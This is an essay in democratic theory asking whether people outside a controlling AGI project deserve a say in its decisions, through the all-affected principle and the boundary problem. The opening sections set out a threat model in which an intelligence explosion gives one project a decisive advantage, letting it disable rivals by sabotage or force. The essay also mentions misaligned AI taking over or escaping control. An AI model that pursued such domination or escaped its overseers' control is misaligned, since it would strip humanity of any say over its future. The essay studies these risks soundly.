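# The All-Affected Principle and the Exclusion of Outsiders from a Controlling AGI Project

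## A controlling AGI project and the people outside it

Under the all-affected principle in democratic theory, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, whether that means a right to be heard, a vote or a veto. Its main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone whom a decision-maker binds or coerces. Political theorists have mostly applied both principles to cases such as migration, pollution and trade. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do, is a harder case. One project might build AGI first and get so far ahead that everyone else on Earth has to live with its decisions. Only the project's members or, at most, the citizens of the country or countries behind it would make those decisions.

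A *controlling project* is a single AGI project whose lead lets it impose its decisions on the rest of the world. Having the best model on the market is not enough, since a company that leads its rivals by a few months and can be shut down by a government controls rather little. The *host nation* is the state where the project operates and whose laws apply to it. *Outsiders* are people who are neither members of the project nor citizens of a state that governs it. *Legitimacy* is the right to make decisions for others, which is different from making good decisions. A controlling project could cure diseases and share its wealth generously and still have no right to settle the world's affairs.

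### From the first AGI to a world government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a controlling AGI project could arise without anyone deliberately founding a world government.

If alignment works, developers can get an AI system to behave as they intend, but somebody still has to decide what behavior to intend and write it down in what developers call a constitution or a model specification. Forethought thinks the obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board final authority over this document, including the power to approve it, rule on cases where its guidance is unclear, and change it. By default, then, the project controls the behavior of its AGI systems and of the later systems it builds.

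AGI could also speed up AI progress. Systems that can do all cognitive work can do AI research, so each generation can help build the next. The result could be an intelligence explosion, a rapid climb from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This matters for control because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival is six months behind. At an ordinary pace of progress, that gap is modest. But if the leader's systems make ten years' worth of progress in those six months, the rival faces technology a decade ahead of its own while still only six months behind.

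A gap like that could amount to a decisive strategic advantage, which Forethought defines as technological and other advantages large enough to make complete world domination possible. In its examples, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, or outmanoeuvre other governments so that they do what it wants. It might also seize the resources of space and shut others out, or use sabotage, persuasion or force to keep anyone else from developing superintelligence. That last power matters most, because a project that can stop rivals from catching up can make its lead permanent.

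The project would then determine what happens next for the world. It could give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing them over to political leaders, but that choice would be the project's alone, and everyone else would have to wait for its decision.

How much of this should one believe? Forethought hedges a good deal. It calls the note work in progress on a line of research that its author does not plan to continue, and it describes the list of powers as speculative. It also names other ways things could go: bottlenecks slow AI down and competitors soon catch up, or misaligned AI takes over, or countries manage an enlightened global response. Whether the first project ends up in control depends on three things that nobody can yet measure:

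- how fast AI capabilities improve once AI does the research
- how long the fast improvement lasts before it levels off, and so how capable the resulting systems become
- how far the project can manage all this alone, without chips, data centres or other help from third parties who could refuse

If progress is fast but brief, rivals catch up, and if it is fast and long but depends on a foreign supplier's machines, the supplier has bargaining power. Forethought claims only that present evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. This claim justifies planning for a controlling project, but it is much weaker than a forecast that there will be one. The scenario also assumes that alignment succeeds. If it fails, the project's members lose control along with everyone else, and the question of whom they should have included becomes moot.

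### A company, a state or a coalition

The argument also makes an exception for cases where others restrain the project quickly enough to keep it from gaining its advantage. Whether they can do so depends on who owns the project.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely of the three candidates to become a world government. The company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force, or threaten to, once the danger is clear. This is a real check on the company, but it serves the host nation. The result would be a state project, which Forethought expects the government to set up in haste and without other countries. The takeover would change who decides, but somebody in Nairobi would still have no part in the decision.

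If the government is too slow, a company would control the project, and even fewer people would hold power. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to handle political power. The AI might answer to the chief executive alone. If it answers to the company's formal structure instead, the chief executive could still outwit the board, collude with it, or start to ignore it once AGI exists. Even if none of that happens, power would rest with the largest shareholders.

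A state that runs its own project has no stronger authority above it at home. Other countries could bargain for a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, by threatening war or threatening to withhold components that chip factories need. The threat to withhold components is somewhat credible, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies worldwide, fewer than make controlled goods for the nuclear trade, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

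A coalition of states could contain that entire supply chain. It would have more hard power than any one member and fewer potential adversaries, so threats from outside would be less likely to work. Forethought nonetheless prefers a coalition of democracies, mainly as protection against autocracy. If one member government turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Belfield likewise argues that a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies could be more legitimate and safer than one led by big technology firms or by a single state.

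Moving from a company to a state to a coalition brings more people inside the project, but it leaves the people still outside with less power to resist. A coalition replaces checks from abroad with its members' checks on one another, and outsiders have no part in these.

### What it would decide, and for how many

Whoever owned it, a controlling project would take at least five decisions that reach everyone.

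1. *Whether and when to build AGI, and at what risk.* The risk does not stay with those who choose to run it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share offering warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can read that warning and decline to buy. Humanity has no equivalent option.

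2. *Which values to give the AI.* This includes who may amend the constitution later, and who rules on the cases that it leaves open.

3. *Who gets access.* The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), notes that an AGI company would choose which products to make, whom to sell them to, at what price and with what limits on their use. The host government might forbid sales abroad, and might keep the strongest systems from its own citizens too.

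4. *Whether to stop others from building.* The mild versions are legal and commercial: the host nation restricts access to advanced chips, or the leading company buys up its competitors while the government waives antitrust law. The severe versions are the sabotage and force on Forethought's list.

5. *What political order follows.* Somebody would have to settle whether the project keeps its power, shares it or gives it up, and on what timetable. Forethought would like the first arrangement to be explicitly temporary, on the ground that people will design a better one after more thought and with the help of advanced AI.

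The decision to build, the first of these, comes before the project controls anything, unlike the rest. Other governments still have their ordinary means of pressure at that point. Bostrom notes that they can regulate AI products within their borders, press the host government through diplomacy and trade, and, as a last resort, seize any data centres on their territory. These measures work because the company wants a market or the host wants something from other states. A decisive advantage would remove most of those incentives, so outsiders have the most influence early on, when it is least clear that they will need it.

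The five also differ in whether they clearly involve coercion. Stopping a rival by force is coercion under any definition, while declining to sell someone a model affects that person, perhaps enormously, without obviously coercing them. This is why the two democratic principles can give different answers.

Bostrom gives figures for how much of the world would be excluded from a project nationalized by the United States. The country has about 4.2% of the world's population, so 95.8% of people would have no ownership or influence. The excluded countries produce 74% of the world's economic output at market exchange rates, or 85% after adjusting for purchasing power.

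Bostrom has a reason to emphasize these numbers, because he uses them to argue against nationalization and for his own plan, in which people and governments around the world could buy voting shares in the developer. They are still hard to dispute, and if anything they overstate how many people a national project would represent. The 4.2% includes children and other residents who cannot vote. Using it also assumes that American voters would keep effective control, which Bostrom doubts. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and Harry Truman, then vice president, did not learn of it until after Franklin Roosevelt died. A coalition would represent more people than a single country would, but the kind that Forethought has in mind would still represent only hundreds of millions of the world's 8 billion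 people.

### Who leads now

No controlling project exists today. Several companies are competing to build the most capable AI, and none controls the outcome. Competition limits what each can decide because, as Bostrom observes, if one company holds back a product it thinks is harmful, another may well fill the gap. When he wrote, in June 2025, no national government or international body was publicly known to run a frontier AI project, and no government has publicly taken over a leading developer since.

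American policy has lately favoured leaving the companies in charge. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on what the administration now calls "Super Intelligence". President Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu summarises the accord as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. By Basu's account, the promised controls include outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and there is a vague mention of possible later laws. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*,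 described a June order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Washington has its own national AI effort, the Genesis Mission, which works through the Energy Department's laboratories. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents it as a platform for scientific research, and it does not compete with the companies to build AGI.

China has a crowded field too. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big names from other parts of the Chinese technology industry have recently started developing large language models.

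None of this rules out a single project later. A government could merge the companies, or one company could pull away from the rest, as Forethought describes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) denies that a merger is inevitable. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Outsiders would also lose the benefit of competition, which gives companies a strong incentive to sell better systems sooner, to more people and for less money. A single project's designers could write in rules to keep access open, but the project could go back on those rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

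The proposals that come closest to a state project concern ownership. In June 2026 Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% stake in AI companies, which *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) called a recipe for disaster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving US sovereign funds 5% of each leading company's equity, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). At the end of October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for outright public ownership. A government that held half of every leading developer would be partway to a single project under a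 single owner. All four proposals would give the American state a larger share of the companies' profits or control. None would include anyone from the 95.8% of the world's population outside the United States, and full nationalization would remove the current foreign shareholders.

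## The democratic boundary problem

Anyone who complains that a decision left people out assumes that those people were entitled to take part. Defending the complaint requires saying who belongs to the *demos*, the set of people entitled to take part in a democratic decision. Democratic procedures are of little help with this, because somebody has to draw up the list of voters before a vote can be held. If the list is also chosen by vote, somebody must already have decided who votes on it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

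Ivor Jennings, a British lawyer, wrote in 1956: "The people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." The American political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that almost all the great philosophers of democracy had neglected the question of who the people are. Frederick Whelan named the problem in a 1983 essay, and Arrhenius quotes his conclusion at length in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. Whelan argued that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it presupposes a group and cannot settle who should be in it. He hoped that admitting this would temper some of the larger claims people make for democracy, such as that it is the only foundation of legitimate government. Dahl was nearly as pessimistic by 1989, when he wrote that democratic ideas yield no definitive answer.

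### A referendum in the host nation

Suppose the host nation asks its citizens whether to build AGI. The wording is clear, the campaign is honest, every adult citizen can vote, and 60% vote yes.

The vote settles much of the dispute among the citizens. The 40% who lost had the same vote as everyone else and the same chance to persuade their neighbours. They may still think the decision is terrible, but they cannot say that others made it without giving them a say. Most democrats would tell them to accept the result for now and campaign to reverse it.

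Now a woman in Nairobi objects that the project will change her life too and that nobody asked her. The government can point to the 60%, but even a 99% majority would not answer her objection. It would only show what the people on the list wanted, and she objects to being left off the list.

The government might then hold a second referendum on whether foreigners should have voted in the first. If only citizens vote in it, the result depends on the list she disputes. If foreigners vote as well, the government has already conceded her point. A third referendum, on who should vote in the second, has the same defect, and so does every one after it. In practice the chain stops when somebody sets the list of voters without a vote. States did this long ago, through wars, treaties and nationality laws.

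Measuring the 60% majority against the world's population is no more neutral than measuring it against the host's electorate. If the host is the United States, with about 4.2% of the world's population, a 60% majority amounts to about 2.5% of humanity, even if every resident votes. But dividing by the world's population assumes that the world was the right electorate, which is what the woman in Nairobi has to show.

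People have disagreed about who should vote in real referendums. The Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland went to a vote in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while only their government represented the people of Great Britain. As Arrhenius points out, an old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would regard either electorate as a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats, and another vote could not have settled their disagreement, because each would have wanted a different electorate for that vote too.

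Arrhenius has a hypothetical case that is closer to AGI. The US government plans a nuclear test in the atmosphere and expects the fallout to kill several people. A test over the Nevada desert would kill Americans, while the wind would carry fallout from a test near the Mexican border into Mexico. In a referendum, a vast majority vote for the border site. Anyone who thinks a state's citizens are automatically the right demos has to call this decision democratically faultless. In a milder, real case, Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen, and the Danes had hardly any influence over the choice of site.

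The host nation has a stronger case in the AGI referendum than in the fallout vote, because its citizens would share the worst danger. If the system escapes control, it threatens Americans and Kenyans alike, so American voters have a selfish reason for caution that also protects Kenyans. But voters who expect most of the gains may accept a risk that people who expect few of them would refuse. On later decisions, such as who gets access to the technology, the citizens could also vote to benefit themselves.

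### Looking for a list without a vote

Whelan's regress arises only if democracy is just a procedure. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that democracy also consists of values, with equality at the centre, and that one can ask what those values imply about membership.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter accepted some strange consequences of the purely procedural view. He thought that every people must be left to define itself, so outsiders may disapprove of a society that denies the vote to women or religious dissenters, but they should not call it undemocratic. Dahl replied that Britain would then have been a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. By Schumpeter's test, an AGI company could run the world and call the arrangement democratic if its dozen directors voted scrupulously on every question.

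Arrhenius answers Whelan by separating democracy as a decision method from democracy as an ideal. People adopt a method for a purpose, and that purpose determines who should use it. A utilitarian, for example, wants the greatest total well-being and would distribute votes in whatever way produces it. The method cannot determine its own voters, but this is no criticism of it, because nobody should have expected it to. If democracy is instead an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power, the ideal may contain a standard for membership. In both cases, voters are chosen for a reason, so no earlier vote is needed to choose them.

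This stops the regress but doesn't produce agreement. Song starts from political equality and concludes that the territorial state should bound the demos. Other theorists start from the people a decision affects, or those a decision-maker coerces, and end up including almost everyone on Earth.

A further practical difficulty, as Theuns (2021) argues in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, is that even a correct standard would need someone to apply it. Someone has to rule on the hard cases, and someone has to appoint that person. These are political decisions with wide effects, so one can ask who was entitled to make them, and the regress starts again.

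For most decisions this is a serious objection. An official who had to list everyone with an interest in Barsebäck would need to draw a line somewhere in Denmark, and people just beyond it would protest. A controlling project is an easier case because its decisions affect everyone, so a standard based on effects would include everyone. Theuns grants that a demos of all humanity would remove the problem, but he objects that citizens could not hold a global democracy to account. Some disputes about whom to include would remain, such as the voting age and whether proxies should speak for future generations, but none of them would justify excluding everyone outside the host nation.

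### Domain, constituency and scope

So far the only question has been who votes. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, thinks that most of the literature has made the same mistake. He distinguishes three variables. The *domain* is where and to whom decisions apply. The *constituency* is the set of people who take part in making them. The *scope* is the range of matters they may decide. (Dahl used "domain" for the people who make up the deciding unit, which is closer to Miller's constituency.)

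Miller's example of limited scope is Oxford City Council, which decides about rubbish collection but has no power over health services. Nobody thinks this makes Oxford undemocratic. Comparing the council with a state and a controlling AGI project shows where the problem arises.

| Decision-maker | Domain | Constituency | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford City Council | The city | The city's voters, through their councillors | Some local matters |
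| A democratic state | Its territory | Its citizens | Almost everything |
| A controlling project | The whole world | Its members or, at most, the host nation's citizens | Almost everything |

In Miller's ideal case, a body of people decides matters that are properly theirs, for an area that they and only they inhabit. A democratic state comes reasonably close. A controlling AGI project has the reach of a world government, but only the people of a single country or the members of a boardroom make its decisions.

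Changing any of the three variables can correct a mismatch, so including the outsiders is only one remedy. In the fallout case, the United States could give Mexicans a vote on the test site. It could also test over Nevada, or not test at all, and then Mexicans would not need a vote. Miller similarly suggests that states should stop making laws that criminalise what foreigners do abroad, except where self-defence requires them, rather than enfranchise everyone such laws might reach. He thinks states should control cross-border crime through reciprocal agreements.

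For AGI, the remedies would look roughly like this:

- *Widen the constituency.* People or governments outside the host nation get votes, seats or vetoes in the project.
- *Shrink the domain.* The host nation gives up any claim to disable foreign projects or dictate to other countries, and negotiates common rules with them.
- *Shrink the scope.* The project may do research and sell products, but other bodies decide who else may build AGI and what political order follows.

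The effect of the first remedy depends largely on what sort of say outsiders get. Miller warns that adding people to a decision need not change the outcome, because the existing majority can outvote them and may even harden its position when newcomers challenge it. This would certainly apply if outsiders received two seats on a board of fifteen. If everyone in the world had an equal vote, the host nation's citizens would be the small minority and could be outvoted on a project in their own country.

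The other two remedies suit an outsider who objects that strangers are about to rule her, because she only wants them to leave her country alone. The remedies do nothing for someone who fears being left behind, since a project that kept strictly to its own territory might also keep its medicines and wealth there. A host nation also cannot shrink the domain of every decision. It could move the nuclear test to a desert, but moving a data centre would not protect anyone from an AGI accident that threatens all of humanity. The host can either give others a part in the decision to build or not build.

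All three remedies also work only if the project obeys them. Once it had a decisive advantage, it could break a promise not to act outside its home country as easily as it could ignore a vote that went against it.

*Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), a chapter in a volume on democratic inclusion, discusses a similar trio of membership, jurisdiction and territory, and argues that people should settle the three together. The referendum shows why, because whom to ask depends on what the project will do. If the ballot describes a research programme that will stay within national borders and leave other countries free to build their own systems, the host nation's citizens look like a sensible group to ask, at least if the danger of a worldwide accident is small. They do not look like a sensible group to ask if it describes a project that will stop everyone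 else from building AGI. The same 60% vote could therefore give the first project a fair claim to legitimacy and the second hardly any.

### If the problem has no solution

Some philosophers still hold that every choice of demos is to some degree arbitrary. Miller describes two opposite conclusions that people draw from this.

The conservative conclusion is to keep the existing units, mainly nation-states. Their borders are more or less accidents of history, but on this view new borders would be just as arbitrary. Miller objects that some changes have plainly helped democracy. Where people found it hard to live under one government, secession or a federal division has sometimes given them governments that worked.

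If the conservative view respects the host nation's borders because they already exist, it must also respect the borders of Kenya and every other state over which a controlling project would gain power. A consistent conservative should therefore want to shrink the project's domain, and should give little weight to a host-nation referendum that lets one unit override all the others.

The radical conclusion is that no boundary is final and that the people it excludes may always challenge it. Miller worries about stability, since a demos that is always arguing about its own membership will struggle to make coherent decisions over time. *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle* tries to address this worry with a procedure for reopening boundaries occasionally, much as constitutions allow for amendments. It starts from Stuart White's scheme, in which a petition with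 enough signatures triggers a citizens' assembly that decides what, if anything, to put to a referendum. Current voters alone could not rule on the exclusion of non-voters. The chapter criticises Britain's votes on Scottish independence and on leaving the European Union partly because politicians presented them as once-in-a-lifetime decisions.

Periodic challenge is poorly suited to AGI, though it is attractive in ordinary politics, where a bad boundary can wait a few years for correction. A project that makes its lead permanent could refuse all later challenges, and a challenge made after a catastrophe would come too late. Outsiders would have to make their challenge before the decision to build.

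Radicals often treat the lack of a solution to the boundary problem as a reason to be suspicious of existing exclusions. *The Demos and Its Critics* (Beckman, Maltais and Hultin Rosenberg, 2019) argues that it instead weakens criticism of common ideas about who may take part. One can see why, because if no demos can ever be legitimate, a demos that leaves out nearly all of humanity is no worse in this respect than one that leaves out a handful of people. A critic of the host nation's referendum needs a standard by which some lists of voters are better than others.

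Theuns offers a way to criticise exclusion without first solving the boundary problem. He accepts that no people ever voted itself into existence, but denies that this makes democracy illegitimate. People who lived under autocrats demanded a part in government and eventually won it, which put right a particular wrong without a theory of the perfect electorate. If Theuns is right, the woman in Nairobi has to show that the project governs her, but she does not have to list all the world's rightful voters before her objection counts.

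## The all-affected principle

Under the all-affected principle, the Nairobi woman's objection needs no further argument, because the project affects her interests. She does not have to be a citizen of the host nation or live under its laws.

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to the sixth-century law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, which contains the maxim "what touches all similarly must be approved by all". Taken literally, the maxim would give every person a veto, which is a stronger requirement than any that theorists defend today.

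The modern discussion starts with Dahl, who proposed in 1970 that all the people a government's decisions affect should be entitled to take part in governing. He called this "very likely the best general principle of inclusion that you are likely to find". He also recalled a friend in Latin America telling him, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in US elections because those elections affected them so profoundly. Dahl found the thought troubling, but he warned his readers not to dismiss it as absurd.

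Later theorists kept the idea but changed the wording. Arrhenius says that people relevantly affected by a decision should have influence over it, "in some sense and to varying degrees". The political theorist Robert Goodin holds that "all affected interests should have a say". Critics usually target his 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. In *The Principle of Affected Interests* (2013), Fung argues that an individual should have influence over an organisation if and only if its decisions "regularly or deeply affect that individual's important interests".

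### A billionaire with a gun

These clauses sound alike, but they give different answers about who should have a say in a case that Fung and Gray borrow from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021). A billionaire who calls himself T. R. McHooligan decides to cool the planet on his own. From a base in Texas, he fires shells of sulfur into the upper atmosphere, where the sulfur reflects sunlight. Some places get milder weather or escape rising seas, while others get worse storms. The Texas government is too libertarian to object, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice.

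Who can claim a say depends on which organisations the principle covers. Dahl's clause covers only governments, so foreigners could claim a say in whether Washington permits the gun, but they would have no claim on McHooligan, the man who fires it. Fung's clause also covers companies, charities and other bodies that control resources and make decisions with fairly consistent effects. It leaves out people's intimate choices, such as whom to marry, which Robert Nozick had used to ridicule the principle. Firing a gun that cools the planet is plainly not an intimate choice. Applied to AGI, Dahl's restriction would oddly give outsiders a claim against a state project but none against a company that made exactly the same decisions.

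A version of the principle must also specify which interests count. The philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz, a critic of the principle, thinks it obvious that only harms can create a right to take part. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015), he adds that the definition of harm has to exclude "nosy" preferences, such as a religious fundamentalist's distress at what his gay neighbours might be doing. According to Fung and Gray, Mark Warren considers self-development and self-determination especially important interests. If only harms count in the Texas case, the countries that get the storms have a say, but those that the gun would save from the sea do not. People who will lose their homes if the gun is not fired would find this hard to accept. Whether they are harmed depends on what one compares their situation with. The same difficulty arises with AGI, because much of what outsiders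 stand to lose is something they do not yet have.

The threshold for being affected combines the likelihood and size of the effect. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a decision must actually, probably or possibly affect someone's interests. In the Texas case, the decision actually affects people whose weather changes and probably affects those for whom a good climate model forecasts a change. The people it possibly affects include anyone for whom the model might be wrong. As for size, a farmer who loses the monsoon passes any sensible threshold, while someone whose summers cool by a tenth of a degree may not. Fung and Gray conclude that everyone in the world should have a say over the gun because it affects them all, but this follows only if the threshold is low. If it is high, only a few large groups of people in particular places get a say.

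Finally, a version must specify what kind of say follows. It might be a vote, a right to speak at a council or the United Nations, or merely a duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on others. Fung accepts an unusually wide range. He counts influence as passive when decision-makers respond to people's interests without those people doing anything, as when an employer pays decent wages because local norms favour workers. He thinks a single channel of influence, active or passive, can satisfy the principle, although he wants any full set of institutions to leave substantial room for the active kind. This seems too generous for a controlling project. If its engineers happened to care about Kenyans, Kenyans would have influence over it, and they would lose that influence when the engineers stopped caring. (Whether people with more at stake should also get more votes is a further question.)

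### How Goodin gets to everyone

Dahl had noticed that the principle might include a great many people. Goodin argued that, if applied consistently, it includes nearly everyone in nearly every decision.

1. *Shared interests are what justify putting people in one electorate.* Neighbours vote together because they keep affecting one another. In a later essay, Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, breaks this down into the frequency, range, depth and certainty of their interactions. He suggests Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival as a place where national borders might have matched the pattern of interests, because what happened in Japan affected only people in Japan.

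2. *Whom a decision actually affects depends on what the decision turns out to be.* If McHooligan fires, the storm countries suffer. If he doesn't, their weather stays as it was.

3. *What the decision turns out to be depends on who makes it.* With the storm countries voting, the gun may stay silent. Without them, it may fire.

4. *So actual effects cannot determine who votes.* Suppose the storm countries vote and stop the gun. Nothing has then changed for them, so it turns out that they had no right to vote. Suppose instead that they have no vote and the gun fires. Now it turns out that they should have had one. Either way, the list of voters is wrong by its own standard.

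5. *The electorate must therefore include everyone whom any option on the ballot could affect.*

6. *Somebody also chose which options to put on the ballot.* That choice affects people too, including people who care about an option that somebody left off.

7. *Almost anything could have been on the ballot.* Lagerspetz puts this in terms of resources: any dollar or hour spent on one purpose could have gone to another. A council that repairs a road could have sent the money to Nairobi.

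Goodin accepts the conclusion that the ideal is "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He concedes that this is impractical and looks for a workable second best, such as international law that would let people claim compensation for harm caused by others' decisions. With AGI, compensation would work much better for lost jobs than for a catastrophe that left no one alive to pay or receive it.

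Fung thinks step 4 is too quick. He imagines two neighboring towns, A and B, that for years do nothing to trouble each other and are content with separate councils. Then A starts building power plants whose fumes drift into B, which gives B's residents a claim to influence A's decisions. The right boundary therefore changes over time with what people decide, but Fung sees nothing incoherent in that, provided that people keep adjusting the boundary and the periods when it is wrong are fairly short. Like periodic challenges to boundaries, then, his answer works for towns but not for a project that has made its lead permanent.

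Arrhenius has a better answer, which is to measure the difference between the options instead of comparing each outcome with the status quo. In his example, Policy 1 gives group X a gain of 10 units and group Y a loss of 10, while Policy 2 gives X a gain of 5 and leaves Y at zero. Compared with the status quo, Policy 1 affects Y but Policy 2 does not, so we can't tell whether Y should vote until the vote is over. Compared with each other, the policies differ by 10 units for Y and 5 for X, and those stakes are the same whichever policy wins. The storm countries therefore have a stake in the vote on the gun even if the gun never fires. This removes the circularity in steps 2 to 4, and it includes only the people with something at stake between these options, so there is no need to move from actual effects to every conceivable one.

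Step 6 is harder to dismiss. Suppose the AGI project holds a vote on whether to switch on the system in March or in June. A Kenyan may have almost nothing at stake in that choice, but a great deal at stake in an option that isn't on the ballot, which is not to switch it on at all. If stakes count only between the options offered, whoever writes the ballot can shrink the electorate by leaving options off. Arrhenius counts control over the agenda as a form of influence. That suggests a limited repair, in which people with a large stake in a live option, such as not building AGI, get a say in whether it goes on the ballot. Anyone who adopts this repair can stop before step 7, because not building AGI is an option that people propose and governments could choose, whereas nobody on the council was considering a transfer to Nairobi as an alternative to the road.

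### Too many people to draw a boundary

Lagerspetz agrees with Goodin that the expansive reading is the only coherent one, and takes this as a reason to abandon the principle as a way of setting boundaries. People adopted the principle hoping it would show where one democratic unit should end and the next begin. On Goodin's reading, there should ideally be no boundaries at all. Boundaries are still necessary in practice, and the principle does not help decide where to draw them.

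Lagerspetz denies that a smaller electorate can come "close" to the ideal in any clear sense. If all of humanity cannot make a decision, it does not follow that the next largest group, say a state, should make it, since the reasons against a worldwide vote may also be reasons against a national one. Outsiders could use this point to answer a host government's argument that a world referendum on AGI is impossible, so a national referendum is the nearest thing available. Nothing in the principle makes 4% of humanity the natural substitute for all of it, and a randomly chosen assembly of a thousand people from every continent might come nearer.

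Goodin's version has a different drawback for outsiders: it supports too many claims. If the woman in Nairobi is entitled to vote on virtually everything, her claim against a controlling project rests on the same ground as her claim against Oxford City Council over its rubbish collection. Most people will reject the claim about rubbish, and they will then feel free to reject the claim about the project too. She needs a version of the principle that supports her claim against the project but not her claim against the council.

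The principle may also have a more modest use. Fung and Gray distinguish using it as the foundation of democracy, as a yardstick for judging institutions, and as a tripwire, meaning a warning that a decision seriously affects people who have no influence over it. A tripwire does not have to settle where every boundary belongs. It does have to be triggered by AGI but not by decisions about rubbish, which depends on where the threshold is set.

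### The five decisions under a strict version

One of the narrowest versions of the principle that anyone might want counts only large effects on vital interests, such as life, health, livelihood and political freedom, and only where those effects differ between options that people are really considering. Lagerspetz remarks that even the most committed cosmopolitans would give a world government just a handful of genuinely global issues. How many of a controlling project's decisions belong among those issues?

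The question of what political order follows is the easiest of the five. Whether the project keeps its power or gives it up, everyone alive will live under the result. Goodin's four measures all support the same conclusion, since people's dealings with such a project would be frequent, wide-ranging, deep and practically certain. Someone who expects to live very well under it could still have her political freedom at stake.

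Whether to build AGI, and at what risk, is a little harder, because the decision may affect people only by exposing them to a risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the project runs a 1% risk of killing everyone, but nobody dies. A version of the principle that counted only what actually happened would wrongly imply that no outsider had needed a say. A man who plays Russian roulette with someone else's head has done something to her even if the chamber is empty. The natural fix is to count exposure to a serious risk as an effect. Arrhenius would instead scale people's influence to the probability that their interests are at stake. Either approach includes all of humanity if the risk is substantial. If the risk were one in a billion, a high threshold might exclude the Kenyans, but it would exclude the Americans for the same reason, so the shared danger does not justify a vote of the host nation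 alone at any threshold. Delay also harms people everywhere, since people die of diseases that AGI might have cured.

The constitution that the project gives its AI would determine whom the systems obey, when they may use force or deceive people, and who may change these rules later. If the systems run much of the world, those provisions affect everyone's vital interests. The same document might also specify how formally the AI writes or whether it makes jokes, but no strict version of the principle would give everyone a say in those choices. Here too, outsiders are affected because the project has control. When several companies compete, a person who dislikes one company's values can often use a rival's system, so each company's choices matter mostly to its own customers, but under a controlling project there may be no rival system to use.

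Who is entitled to a say in the decision to stop others from building depends on how one describes the decision. If the host nation denies an export licence to one foreign laboratory, the laboratory's staff and perhaps its government lose a great deal, but most people would never notice. A policy of stopping every rival for good removes every alternative supplier and every counterweight to the project. It might also save everyone's life, if one of those rivals was reckless. Everybody then has a great deal at stake, whichever effect is larger. Yet the policy may consist entirely of licence denials, company purchases and acts of sabotage, none of which would pass the threshold alone. Sean Gray argues, as he and Fung report, that the principle should apply to the power behind decisions as well as to each decision. A strict version needs something like this, because otherwise a project could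 take control of the world in steps too small to give anyone a say.

The strict version most clearly leaves people out of decisions about access. An AGI company has to decide what to charge for a subscription, whether a coding tool should launch first in Portuguese or in Korean, and when to retire an old model. These choices matter to customers and competitors, and hardly at all to anyone else. Goodin would say that including the rest of the world does no harm, because people with no interest in the outcome will vote at random and cancel one another out, so if a thousand people have a stake and a million do not, the thousand will still decide. Lagerspetz replies that real voters with no stake have prejudices and mistaken ideas, and could outvote the thousand. He is surely right, and there is no reason to give everyone a vote on such choices.

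Other decisions about access are matters of life and death. Suppose the project has a cure for malaria and is choosing whether to sell it in Africa. The life of the child of the woman in Nairobi may depend on that choice, but a refusal would take away nothing she has today, because she has no cure now. Whether the decision affects her therefore depends on whether we compare the options with each other or count only harms relative to the present. Comparing the options seems the better test. A drowning person is surely affected by a passing boat's decision whether to rescue her, even though she was already in the water. The harm-only test might eventually include the woman in Nairobi too, because if AGI does most of the world's work and she cannot use it, her own work may lose its value and leave her worse off than she is now.

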